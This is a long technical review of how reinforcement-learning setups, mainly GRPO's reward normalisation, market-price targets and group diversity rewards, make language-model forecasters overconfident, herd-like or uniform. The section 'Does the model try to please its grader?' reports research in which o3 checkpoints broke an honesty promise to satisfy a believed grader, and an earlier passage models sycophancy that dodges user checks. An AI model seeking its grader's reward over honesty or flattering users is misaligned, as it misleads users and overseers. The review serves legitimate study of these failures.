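Forecasters this weak almost certainly become more accurate as they move closer to the market price. In one of Levy's examples, the question was whether a ceasefire between Israel and Iran would break down by 11 July 2025. The news summary wrongly implied that it had, and the trained model answered 100 percent, while the traders, who clearly knew more, had the price below 1 percent.

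### When the model has evidence the traders lack

Whether training on prices produces honest estimates depends on whether the traders or the model have more information. If the traders have all the evidence the model has, and their prices are right on average, then among questions that look alike to the model, the average price will equal the share that come true. A model trained on prices will therefore learn the same forecasts as one trained on outcomes, but from far fewer questions. These conditions probably hold for a small model reading a few paragraphs of news.

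Suppose a better model has evidence that justifies 0.7 when the price is 0.5. Levy's reward gives −0.78 for an answer of 0.7 and −0.69 for an answer of 0.5, so it penalizes the model for giving the justified forecast. Scored against the outcome, 0.7 would average −0.61 and 0.5 would still get −0.69. Over many questions, a model trained on prices learns to ignore the kinds of evidence traders ignore and to repeat their habitual mistakes. If events priced at 5 cents happen 3 percent of the time, the model will still answer 5 percent.

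In such cases the price-trained model herds like Prendergast's worker, and any hint about the price makes the herding worse. Levy later searched the 1,024 news summaries used in the research and found that eight gave the current price or one close to it, while ten gave an outdated one. These are too few to explain the results, since the leaked prices could account for at most 0.04 of the gap between any two models. But a forecaster that can search the web will often come across prices, and training on prices will reward it for looking them up.

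The choice between prices and outcomes therefore depends partly on how much data the developer has. A simple example is a model that estimates the probability for one type of question by averaging the answers it is given. Questions of this type come true 70 percent of the time, but their price is always 0.65. Training on prices gives a squared error of 0.0025, however many questions the model sees. Training on outcomes gives an expected squared error of 0.21 divided by the number of questions, which is lower once there are at least 85 of them. If the price is always 0.5, outcomes are better once there are at least six questions. Real training is less efficient than simple averaging, so it would need more questions than this. Levy had only 512 questions on varied subjects and so had good reason to use prices, but a developer with a large archive of settled questions has much less reason to.

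*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges both problems. Training on outcomes pushes a model towards certainty about events that were uncertain at the time, while training only on prices makes it hard to beat the market. One compromise is to blend the two, as *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) does in training a model to predict whether company mergers will go through. Its targets combine the actual outcome with the probability implied by the market seven days after the forecast. The blending parameter falls from 0.3 when a deal is announced to zero as the deal nears its conclusion, which gives the outcome increasing weight.

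Training a model to match a later price partly rewards it for being ahead of the market. If its forecast reflects something that traders discover within the week, the price will have moved toward that forecast by then. A longer wait rewards more of this foresight but also adds more noise from unexpected events. Waiting until the market closes is the same as training on the outcome.

### What an independent forecast is worth

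A client who can look up the market price needs a forecast that improves on it, and a less accurate forecaster can do this better than a more accurate one. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several AI agents search the news and make separate forecasts, and a supervising agent investigates their disagreements. A final statistical step then moves the result further from 50 percent, because language models tend to be too cautious.

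Alur and colleagues tested the system on 322 questions from actively traded prediction markets, asking each question as of five different dates. The market price had a Brier score of 0.111 and the system 0.126, so the market was clearly better. The weighted average of the two that best fitted the outcomes gave the system a weight of 0.33, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.47. This average had a Brier score of 0.106, better than either alone. To score each forecast, they fitted the weights on all the others.

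Some simple algebra shows where the improvement comes from. If the system's forecast gets a weight of w and the price gets the rest, then

combined score = (1 − w) × market's score + w × system's score − w(1 − w) × D,

where D is the average squared distance between the forecast and the price. With a weight of 0.33, the first two terms come to about 0.116. To bring that down to 0.106, D has to be about 0.04, which means that the system typically differed from the market by about 20 percentage points. Not every disagreement is useful, since wild guesses would also increase D but would make the system's own score much worse. A model that reproduced the price perfectly would score 0.111, comfortably beating the AIA Forecaster on its own. But D would then be zero, and no combination of the two could improve on the price.

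The improvement from 0.111 to 0.106 is modest, and the confidence interval may be too narrow if it treats five forecasts on the same question as independent. The system also did well on 76 market questions from ForecastBench, where it scored 0.075 against the market's 0.097 and the best combination gave it a weight of 0.87. This second result is weaker evidence about independent forecasts, because the score of 0.075 matches the one that Alur and colleagues report for the system when it could see the market price. Without the price, it scored 0.085.

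Like Levy, they measured the quality of 1,750 forecasts on markets that were still open by their closeness to the price. The system's average squared distance from the price was 0.052 when it could search the news and 0.091 when it couldn't. On 64 markets that had closed, searching also improved its Brier score against the real outcomes, from 0.361 to 0.100. Closeness to the price is thus a reasonable way to detect large differences in quality, such as that between a forecaster that reads the news and one that doesn't. It is much less suitable for choosing between good forecasters, because the one that adds the most information to the market price may well be the one that disagrees with it more.

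Clients can create a similar pressure by checking a forecast only when it surprises them. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, model a company that wants its AI system to look as reliable in a user's field as the company advertises. Boldness is again a sign of ability, so if the user checks every answer equally often, the company's best policy is to make a less reliable model exaggerate. But checks tend to expose a less reliable model, because its answers are typically further from the truth. If the user checks surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones, the company's best policy moves at least some answers towards the user's existing view. Unlike in Prendergast's model, agreement earns no reward here and helps only because it attracts less scrutiny.

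### Does the model try to please its grader?

Prendergast's worker deliberately figures out what his manager thinks. A model trained on market prices can learn to give answers close to those prices without any such reasoning, but some models do seem to develop a concept of a grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether reinforcement learning makes models side with what they believe the grader wants.

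When a grader and users want the same thing, a model that follows the grader's preferences behaves identically to one that follows the users' preferences. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore made those preferences conflict. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred one style of computer code and users who preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If both copies then wrote code in the style they had learned the grader preferred, they were following the grader and not the users. The documents never described how AI models behaved, so the copies couldn't simply imitate an example.

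The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. In a test with short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones, although the strength of the trend varied by test. When the conflict was between two parties other than the grader, behaviour changed comparatively little. In one test the model had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty and breaking it to finish a task. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent when they said it rewarded honesty.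 For an early version the figures were 40 and 24 percent.

This supports one part of the comparison with yes men. Reinforcement learning can produce a model that acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, even when it has learned that its developers want something else. But the evidence comes from coding tasks, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. None of the tests asked a model to misstate a probability. Levy's models were also far smaller than o3 and saw each of their 512 questions once, so they more likely picked up a habit of giving answers that resemble market prices.

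The distinction would matter to users because a forecaster with a fixed habit will give everyone price-like answers, while one that adapts to its grader might give them only when the context suggests a comparison with the market. It might answer quite differently for a client with no market to consult. The method used on o3 could distinguish these two kinds of forecaster. One copy of a forecaster would be trained on invented documents in which its grader uses market prices and its users care about outcomes, and another copy on documents in which the reverse is true. Both would then answer questions on which the market price was plainly wrong. If their answers differed, the forecaster would be adapting to its grader.

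## AI forecasters scored against their own other attempts

Training a forecaster on real outcomes instead of market prices gives up a smooth target but removes the model's incentive to imitate traders. Each forecast earns a proper score based on what happened. GRPO then compares that score with the scores of the model's other attempts at the same question, which can undo the proper score's incentive to be honest.

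Subtracting the group's mean reward is the harmless one of the comparison's two steps. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that it stays harmless even though all the attempts share one random outcome, so the forecast with the best expected score still gains the most.

Dividing by the standard deviation causes the trouble, although it does no comparable harm in maths. Bay and Yearick explain that for right-or-wrong rewards in large groups, the division effectively replaces the model's success rate q with 2 arcsin √q, which rises with q, so the model still does best by getting the problem right. But a forecasting question can turn out in more than one way, and the rewards for the same set of attempts will be widely spread under one outcome and closely bunched under another, so dividing by the spread changes how much each outcome counts.

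### Two attempts at one question

Bereket and Leskovec analyse this effect in large groups. The following calculation, which is not theirs, shows it in the smallest possible group. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.7, and the model makes two attempts, forecasting 0.70 in one and 0.99 in the other. The reward is the negative Brier score, so higher is better.

| | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
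|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for 0.70 | −0.09 | −0.49 | **−0.21** |
| Reward for 0.99 | −0.0001 | −0.98 | −0.29 |
| Advantage of 0.99, mean subtracted | +0.045 | −0.245 | −0.04 |
| Advantage of 0.99, mean subtracted and divided | +1 | −1 | **+0.4** |

Without division by the standard deviation, the exaggerated forecast usually wins by a little but occasionally loses by a lot, so on average training makes it less likely. With two attempts, the standard deviation is half the gap between the rewards, so after the division the better attempt gets +1 and the worse one gets −1, whatever the size of the gap. The exaggerated forecast of 0.99 wins 70 percent of the time, so it averages +0.4 while the honest forecast averages −0.4.

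The division turns a proper score into a winner-take-all contest, with the same incentive to exaggerate that human contestants face. Changing the scoring rule wouldn't help. Under the logarithmic score, the higher forecast still wins if the event happens and the lower one if it doesn't, so the last row of the table would be the same.

### Larger groups

In a larger group, the size of a win matters again, but the division still distorts it. Let p be the true chance and x a forecast, and let r₁ and r₀ be the rewards for x if the event does and doesn't happen. The model's attempts have average rewards μ₁ and μ₀ in those two cases, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₀. The advantage that x deserves is

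p(r₁ − μ₁) + (1 − p)(r₀ − μ₀).

Bereket and Leskovec show that standard GRPO instead gives it approximately

p(r₁ − μ₁)/(σ₁ + ε) + (1 − p)(r₀ − μ₀)/(σ₀ + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If σ₁ and σ₀ are equal, the division only rescales the advantage. This is the case when the attempts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they might be early in training. The bias appears once the model begins to settle on an answer.

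Suppose the attempts fall between 0.6 and 0.8, around the true chance of 0.7. If the event happens, their rewards range from −0.16 to −0.04, a gap of 0.12. If it doesn't, they range from −0.64 to −0.36, a gap of 0.28. The division therefore shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than the reward for being confident and right, and the model learns as if the event had a chance of about 0.84. Once its attempts have moved up to 0.84, the same calculation gives 0.93, and after they move up again, 0.97. Bereket and Leskovec call this a positive feedback loop.

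When the attempts lie close together, the formula becomes very simple. An attempt that is z standard deviations above the group's average forecast has an expected advantage of

(2p − 1) × z,

whatever that average is and whichever smooth proper score the developer uses. All that the model can learn from such a group is whether the event is more or less likely than not. This explains why the toy model in Bereket and Leskovec's first experiment went to 0.01 or 0.99 in every category.

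It also shows that the result is exaggeration towards the likelier outcome, not contrarianism. If the true chance is 0.7 and the attempts cluster at 0.95, a contrarian and an honest forecaster would both have reason to go lower, but the division still favours going higher. Each attempt is scored against the model's other attempts, but isn't rewarded for differing from them. The push also doesn't depend on what the public thinks. A model with evidence that a 90 percent favourite has slipped to 70 percent will learn to move its forecast back up, against that evidence.

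With more than two possible outcomes, the distortion is less predictable. Ye and colleagues show that in large groups the model learns as if someone had divided each outcome's probability by the spread of rewards under that outcome, then rescaled the results to add up to one. Overconfidence is guaranteed only when more likely outcomes have smaller spreads. Suppose three candidates have chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the rewards are half as spread out when the favourite wins as when either of the others does, the model learns towards 0.67, 0.20 and 0.13. If they are twice as spread out, it learns towards 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, which makes the second candidate the favourite.

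### Synthetic questions, genes and prediction markets

In their experiment with the toy model, Bereket and Leskovec measured calibration error, the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. It was 0.24 with standard GRPO and below 0.01 without the division. It was also below 0.01 for two other training methods that subtract a baseline but don't divide. Every method put its forecast on the correct side of 0.5 about 75 percent of the time, so a developer who checked only that figure would have missed the problem.

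They then trained a real language model, Qwen3-4B, on the results of an experiment. Researchers had used the gene-editing technique CRISPR to turn down one gene at a time in human cells and recorded how the activity of other genes changed. The model estimated the probability that turning down a particular gene would strongly affect a particular pattern of activity. On genes it hadn't seen in training, its calibration error was 0.29 with the division and at most 0.04 with any of the three other methods. Accuracy was again almost the same, at 67 or 68 percent.

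The 0.29 figure comes from a late version of the model trained with standard GRPO, which Bereket and Leskovec tested to see what the forecasts converged to. The model's score on validation questions had started falling early in the run, so 0.29 is not the best that standard GRPO can do. A developer who stopped at the best version would have had a less overconfident model, though probably also one that had learned less.

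Forecasts of world events show a similar pattern. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model in a single pass over 10,000 settled Polymarket questions, each with news headlines from before the forecast date. The reward was the Brier score. After standard GRPO, 39.3 percent of the model's forecasts were below 10 percent or above 90 percent, many of them exactly 0 or 1. In one case the model wrote, "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1". When they removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9 percent.

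Many events on Polymarket are close to certain, so extreme forecasts aren't necessarily overconfident, and 7.9 percent could even be too few. But a forecaster who admits she may be missing something shouldn't give a probability of 1. Turtel and colleagues explain the overconfidence much as in the two-attempt example. Bold forecasts normally gain a little when they are right and lose a lot when they are wrong, and the division reduces this difference. Without the division, some answers slipped into gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for such answers in a larger run on about 100,000 mostly auto-generated questions, and 13.1 percent of the forecasts in that run were extreme.

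On 1,265 later questions, the large-scale version trained without the division was better calibrated than OpenAI's o1, a much larger model, but it remained well behind the market price.

| | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 14-billion-parameter model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| After training without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

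The trained model's forecasts still seemed to contain some information that market prices didn't reflect. In a simulation that bought or sold one share on every question, trading on its forecasts made a profit of $54 on an outlay of $428. A sister model made nearly the same profit, almost all of it from questions priced between 40 and 60 cents. The simulation allowed only one cent per share for trading costs, which may be too little in thin markets.

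The push to extremes doesn't always produce extreme forecasts. Levy's small models, trained on settled questions with the division in place, ended up answering 50 percent every time. The formula predicts this only if the model can't tell likely events from unlikely ones and about half of them happen, so something else probably kept those models from giving extreme answers.

### Forecasters trained on outcomes in 2026

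In the most direct follow-up, Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, to search a news archive and forecast Polymarket events, many of which had more than two possible outcomes. They ran the training with and without the division, first with a Brier reward and then with a logarithmic one. Their Brier score adds up the squared errors for all the options, so it runs from 0 (best) to 2. The model scored 0.731 before training. After training with the logarithmic reward, it scored 0.687 without the division and 0.779 with it, so training with the division made its forecasts worse.

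With the Brier reward, the scores were 0.673 and 0.763, but part of that gap arose because 121 of the 3,188 answers in the run with the division were malformed. When Ye and colleagues compared only questions that both versions had answered properly, the difference in the quality of the probabilities remained significant under both rewards. The difference in how often the model's favourite won was not significant. The model could still tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones, but its probabilities were too extreme. The theory assumes that all the attempts have the same evidence, so it doesn't strictly cover this experiment, in which each attempt ran its own searches, but the results suggest that the bias occurs here too.

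Ye and colleagues' best model, trained without the division, forecast each event on several dates before it was settled, and each forecast was scored against the outcome. Training lowered its Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626. To find out why, they gave the trained and untrained models the same articles, and the trained one scored about 0.06 better. Giving a model the articles found by the trained model instead of the untrained one improved its score by only 0.011 to 0.016, so most of the benefit came from turning evidence into better probabilities. The crowd still did better, typically giving the actual outcome about 1.5 times as much probability as the trained model did, down from about twice as much before training.

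Even without the division, some proper scores work better for training than others. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B with five strictly proper rules, all without the division. They also left out the penalty for departing from a reference model, because it would make the model trade forecast quality against staying close to its earlier version. All five versions beat the untrained model, whose calibration error was 0.110. The logarithmic reward reduced this to 0.043 and the Brier reward to 0.057, but a rule called Beta(8,8) reduced it only to 0.095.

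The Beta(8,8) scoring rule mainly penalizes errors in forecasts near 0.5. The penalty for a small misstatement is about 1,300 times smaller when the true chance is 0.9 than when it is 0.5. Honest forecasts still get the best expected score under this rule, but the incentive for honesty in confident forecasts is so weak that it may have little effect in a finite training run. The main comparison used one run per rule, so the smaller differences between the rules could be due to chance.

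Other groups also got good results by training on outcomes. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) improved the Brier score of the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B by 27 percent and halved its calibration error. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, the forecasting company Mantic describes training GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 questions with a Brier reward and no division. On a Metaculus scale where always saying 50 percent earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100, the model rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the leading general models it was compared with. Its forecasts also differed from theirs in useful ways, as the best combination of five forecasts on the test questions used two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

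Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a smaller search agent with a Brier reward and cut its calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128. They describe the method only as GRPO, so the result is poor evidence for or against the division. They also report that the agent beat Claude Opus 4.5, with a Brier score of 0.254 against 0.256. But always answering 50 percent would have scored 0.250, so neither model's forecasts were much use by themselves on these questions, which excluded any that were nearly settled according to market prices.

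Afifi and colleagues hid the market price from the agent during training and in the main tests. When they made it available, every model moved close to the crowd, which scored 0.189, and none reliably beat it. Rewarding a model based on outcomes removes the incentive to match a price that the model's evidence shows is wrong, but it doesn't discourage copying a price that is more accurate than the model's own forecast.

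### Do training recipes still divide?

Developers of forecasting models have largely stopped dividing by the standard deviation of the attempts' scores. Turtel's group, Mantic's group, and Ye and colleagues all left this step out, and Ye and colleagues list other forecasting work that does the same. Outside forecasting, the division is still part of the standard formula. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (October 2026) treats it as standard and finds that dropping it makes little difference to a small model learning school maths.

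Two papers report results that favor keeping the division. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) reports that on harder school maths problems, a model trained with the division was about seven percentage points ahead of one trained without it after 300 steps, although the lead later narrowed. *GDPO* (2026) trained models to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. Without the division, a 1.5-billion-parameter model never learned the format, while with standard GRPO it got the format right 76 percent of the time.

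The case for dividing is weaker when rewards come in degrees. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) points out that rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 reflect much larger differences in quality than rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, but dividing can make the two groups look alike. Its default recipe only subtracts the mean, though the paper calls division reasonable for pass-or-fail rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) also drops the division, after finding that doing so raised a measure of how faithfully a model expresses its uncertainty by an average of 0.06.

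A possible compromise is to divide by the spread of rewards across a whole batch of questions. A single event's outcome hardly affects that spread, so the two outcomes would keep nearly their proper weights. In the maths experiments of *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, this worked less well than dividing by the spread within each question, so a developer training one model on both maths and forecasting might prefer to treat the two kinds of question differently. The greater risk is that someone adds forecasting questions to a general training run without changing the formula. The model would still pick the right outcome about as often as before, so the exaggeration would show up only in a check of its stated probabilities.

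## Rewards that depend on what the rest of the group answered

Subtracting the group's mean reward is harmless as long as one sampled answer can't change the rewards of the others. This condition fails when a human forecaster's number is included in the crowd's average, and she gains by reporting a number that differs from her true estimate. A language model's answers also affect one another's rewards whenever a developer rewards variety among them.

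Developers add rewards for variety because ordinary rewards don't account for it. When a question has many right answers, GRPO gives them all the same advantage, as *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, so nothing in the reward stops the model from settling on one of them. Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, describe models that keep producing the same few answers even when many would be acceptable. They lower an answer's reward as more of its group shares it. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) introduces DARLING, which multiplies each answer's quality by how much its meaning differs from the rest of the group. Other rewards depend on how well the group as a whole reproduces a distribution, such as the way a country's adults answered a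 survey.

These rewards usually go into GRPO unchanged. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that GRPO's subtraction of the group's average reward then changes what the model learns, and usually works against the variety the rewards are meant to encourage.

### An answer's effect on its groupmates

Suppose the model samples K answers to a question. Gao and colleagues define two quantities for any answer y. Its own value, own(y), is y's expected reward, averaged over what the other K − 1 answers might be. Its externality, ext(y), is the expected total reward of those other answers when y is in their group.

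The developer wants the group's average reward to be as high as possible. Making y more likely changes that average both through what y earns and through what y does to the others. The correct update is therefore the average, over sampled answers, of

(own(y) + ext(y)) × ∇ log π(y).

GRPO instead subtracts the group mean from y's reward. As Bay and Yearick showed, this is the same, up to a constant factor, as subtracting the average reward of the other K − 1 answers. When y is in the group, that average can be expected to equal ext(y)/(K − 1), so the update becomes the average of

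(own(y) − ext(y)/(K − 1)) × ∇ log π(y).

With an ordinary reward, ext(y) is the same for every answer y, and subtracting a constant has no effect. When the reward depends on the group, GRPO weights an answer's effect on its groupmates' rewards by −1/(K − 1) instead of the correct +1. An answer can then gain probability by lowering the others' rewards as well as by raising its own.

Gao and colleagues call this a zero-sum tournament because the advantages in a group always add up to zero. They compare it to natural selection in a small population, which can favour spite, since an animal can gain an advantage over its few rivals by harming them more than it harms itself. The negative weight shrinks towards zero in larger groups, but a weight of zero only means that the update doesn't account for the externality.

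A developer may not want to credit an answer for its groupmates' rewards, and may instead want each answer to do as well as it can with the others held fixed. That would call for a weight of zero. Gao and colleagues reply that a negative weight wouldn't serve that aim either, and that developers judge these methods by properties of the whole set of answers, such as its coverage or its distance from a target distribution. They also dispute Anschel and colleagues' argument that the standard update stays unbiased because the reward formula doesn't contain the model's parameters. The formula doesn't contain them, but the baseline still depends on the answer being judged, through its groupmates' rewards.

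### Two good answers, or one good answer twice

The effect is strongest with two samples. Suppose each answer's reward is its quality multiplied by 1 + 2D, where D is 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they are the same. Two different answers of quality 0.8 get 2.4 each, while the same answer given twice gets 0.8 each time. The developer prefers the first pair. But the two rewards within each pair are equal, so each reward equals the group mean, every advantage is zero, and GRPO doesn't favor the first pair over the second.

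If the answers differ in quality, the bonus does affect the update, in an unhelpful way. The first answer's advantage is

½ × (its quality − the other's quality) × (1 + 2D).

If two answers have qualities of 0.8 and 0.6, the better one gets +0.1 when they are similar and +0.3 when they differ. The variety bonus triples the push towards the better answer only in groups that are already varied, and a larger bonus would make this worse.

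With more than two samples, some of the bonus survives. Consider a simple bonus for each pair of answers that differ, added to the quality. A difference between two answers pays both of them equally, so making an answer more distinctive raises its externality by as much as its own value. The correct update counts both, for a total weight of 2. GRPO counts 1 − 1/(K − 1). The share that survives is therefore

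(K − 2) / (2(K − 1)),

which is 0 with two samples, 1/3 with four and 3/7 with eight. It approaches one half as the group grows but never reaches it. Training with a baseline that doesn't depend on the group keeps exactly half, because it counts the own value and ignores the externality.

### Why a contest ends in agreement

A model trained by a tournament among samples converges on one answer, rather than producing the contrarian answers one might expect from human contestants, who gain by standing apart from their rivals.

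The reason is that two different answers differ from each other by the same amount, so neither gains an advantage by being different. This is true even of a reward that seems to encourage contrarianism. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a "linear minority reward", equal to one minus an answer's share of the group. In a group of two, different answers earn 0.5 each and identical ones earn 0 each, so the advantages are zero either way. One answer can gain an advantage only through something the other doesn't share, such as higher quality. Training makes that answer more likely, so the model samples it more often, and nothing counteracts this when both samples are the same.

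To train a model to match a population's answers, Gao and colleagues reward each answer with twice its share in the target population, minus the fraction of the other samples in its group that gave the same answer. The average reward is highest when the distribution of the model's answers matches the target. Suppose 45 percent of people choose the first option in a survey, 30 percent the second, 15 percent the third and 10 percent the fourth. If two samples choose the first and second options, they earn 0.9 and 0.6, so the first option gains probability and the second loses it. If both choose the first, each earns −0.1, but their advantages are zero because the rewards are equal. The majority answer therefore never loses probability in groups of two, since it either earns more than a less popular answer or ties with itself.

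In larger groups, a lone dissenter scores higher than groupmates that all gave the same answer, so the penalty for crowding has some effect, but it is still too weak. At the correct strength, it offsets the first option's 15-point lead in popularity once the model gives that option 15 points more often than the second. With four samples, only a third of the penalty remains, so it doesn't offset that lead until the model gives the first option 45 points more often. With eight samples, the figure is 35 points. The table shows where each method ends up.

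| | First option | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target population | 45% | 30% | 15% | 10% |
| GRPO, two samples | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO, four samples | 72.5% | 27.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO, eight samples | 67.5% | 32.5% | 0% | 0% |
| No group baseline | 63.3% | 33.3% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Corrected update (Team-GRPO) | 45% | 30% | 15% | 10% |

Some developers want sampled answers to compete, as in *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), which pits reports against one another to train a model in long-form writing. If each answer's reward is its share of the group's wins, the total reward is fixed. Gao and colleagues find that subtracting the mean then only makes the wins count slightly more, which they consider harmless by itself. Problems arise when the competition is unintended and the group was supposed to work as a team.

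### Survey answers

Gao and colleagues first checked the theory on a task simple enough that they could read the model's probabilities directly. They had Qwen3.5-9B choose among four options worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, with a bonus for answers that differed from others in the same group. With two samples per group, GRPO put all the probability on the best option even when the bonus was five times that option's value. In all 12 runs for which the theory gives an exact answer, the trained probabilities differed from the predicted ones by a total of at most 0.018 across the four options.

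They then used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the distribution of answers in many countries. The prompt told the model to imagine being a randomly selected adult in a given country and to reply with the letter of one option. Training used 32,372 combinations of question and country, and the test used 1,154 more, drawn from 510 questions that the model hadn't seen. To calculate the error, they squared the difference between the model's share and the country's share for each option, then added up the squares. The untrained model's error was 0.197.

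| Error after training | Two samples | Four samples | Eight samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| No group baseline | 0.131 | same expected update | same expected update |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

With two samples, GRPO more than doubled the error it was supposed to reduce. On 97 percent of the test items, at least nine in ten of the trained model's answers were the same. Anyone using such a model in place of a survey would conclude that nearly every country is close to unanimous on nearly every question. Dividing by the standard deviation made no real difference, with an error of 0.508.

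The collapse occurred with two samples. With four or eight, GRPO ended slightly closer to the human answers than the untrained model, though its error was still more than twice that of the corrected update. The published methods that Gao and colleagues review mostly use groups of 8 to 64, so their users should expect too little variety more often than total agreement. However, some people advocate two-sample training because it takes less compute.

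The predictions came before the runs, so the experiment is more convincing than a comparison of methods alone. Across 13 configurations, the correlation between the predicted and measured share of the most common answer was 0.995. The trained models' answers were on average slightly less concentrated than predicted.

### Open-ended questions

NoveltyBench tests whether a model can give several good answers to an open-ended request. Each model answers every prompt ten times. The benchmark counts the distinct answers and computes a "utility", which sums the quality of the new answers, giving less weight to later ones. Gao and colleagues trained on 4,000 prompts from real conversations, with a DARLING-type reward, and tested on 400 others. The figures are averages over three runs.

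| | Distinct answers out of ten | Utility | Quality of first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 4.33 | 4.01 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, two samples | 2.65 | 3.44 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, two samples | 4.56 | 4.61 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, eight samples | 3.51 | 4.12 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, eight samples | 4.55 | 4.68 | 8.70 |

When asked for a random prime number between 1 and 50, the model trained by GRPO with two samples answered 23 in seven of ten attempts, while the Team-GRPO model named six different primes. A larger bonus made GRPO's answers more alike, as the formula for two samples implies. When Gao and colleagues raised the bonus coefficient from 0.25 to 2, the average distance between answers in GRPO's training groups fell from 0.193 to 0.147.

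The reward model used in training and the benchmark's scorer come from the same family, which could have inflated the results. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge instead, Team-GRPO led in utility by 0.61 with two samples and by 0.26 with eight, both clearly above zero.

Judging by the quality of first answers, a person who asks only once is better off with the GRPO model, as expected from training on quality alone. Team-GRPO gives up some of this quality for variety because its reward includes a diversity bonus, which is inappropriate for some questions. When asked for the single best first phone for a teenager, the Team-GRPO model recommended six different phones in ten attempts, each with its own justification, so the advice depended largely on chance. The GRPO model recommended the same phone seven times. A diversity bonus suits requests with many equally good answers, but when the model's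 evidence favours one answer, the bonus rewards the model for sometimes recommending another.

### Paying each answer for what it adds

Team-GRPO corrects the update by crediting each answer with what it adds to the group. Let R be the group's total reward and R₋ₖ the total that the other answers would have earned as a group of their own, without answer k. The advantage is

Aₖ = R − K/(K − 1) × R₋ₖ,

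which is K times the change that answer k makes to the group's mean reward. The second term doesn't depend on answer k, so it can serve as a harmless baseline. The first term includes both the answer's own reward and its effect on the others, each with a weight of +1.

Suppose four equally good answers are A, A, A and B, and each earns the fraction of its groupmates that differ from it. Each A earns 1/3 and B earns 1, for a total of 2. GRPO gives each A an advantage of −0.17 and B +0.5. Without B, the three A's would earn nothing, so Team-GRPO gives B +2. Without one of the A's, the other three answers would still earn a total of 2, so each A gets −0.67. These advantages are four times as large as under GRPO, but part of the increase is a bigger step that would also amplify differences in quality. Relative to quality, the bonus for differing counts three times as much as under GRPO.

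The correction takes little extra computation when the reward compares answers in pairs. The program already has every pairwise distance, so it can leave out one answer at a time without running any model again. If a judge has to score the whole set at once, the correction needs K extra calls to the judge. It also makes the updates noisier. In the examples that Gao and colleagues computed, the variance was 1.1 to 2.1 times as high for groups of four or more. In a group of two, leaving out one answer leaves a single answer, which has no diversity to measure. Gao and colleagues instead use an estimate based on that answer and on other questions in the batch.

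A developer can sometimes get the same result by raising the bonus. For a bonus that pays both members of a pair equally, the right multiplier is 2(K − 1)/(K − 2), which is 3 with four samples and 7/3 with eight. With two samples no multiplier works, because the bonus has no effect to multiply. No multiplier can fully repair a reward of the DARLING type, in which a good answer earns more than a poor one for the same difference, but the remaining loss may be small in larger groups. In calculations with graded quality and continuous distances, the best coefficient brought GRPO to 11 percent of the best achievable objective with two samples, 89 percent with four and 96 percent with eight. A developer who uses groups of eight and tunes the bonus carefully therefore has little to gain from Team-GRPO on such a reward.

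Using larger groups alone is less reliable. When the reward was correctness multiplied by the number of different strategies in the group, GRPO reached 67 percent of the best objective value with two samples. With eight, it settled on a single correct strategy and reached only 44 percent. Across the six kinds of reward that Gao and colleagues computed, GRPO never did better than training without a group baseline.

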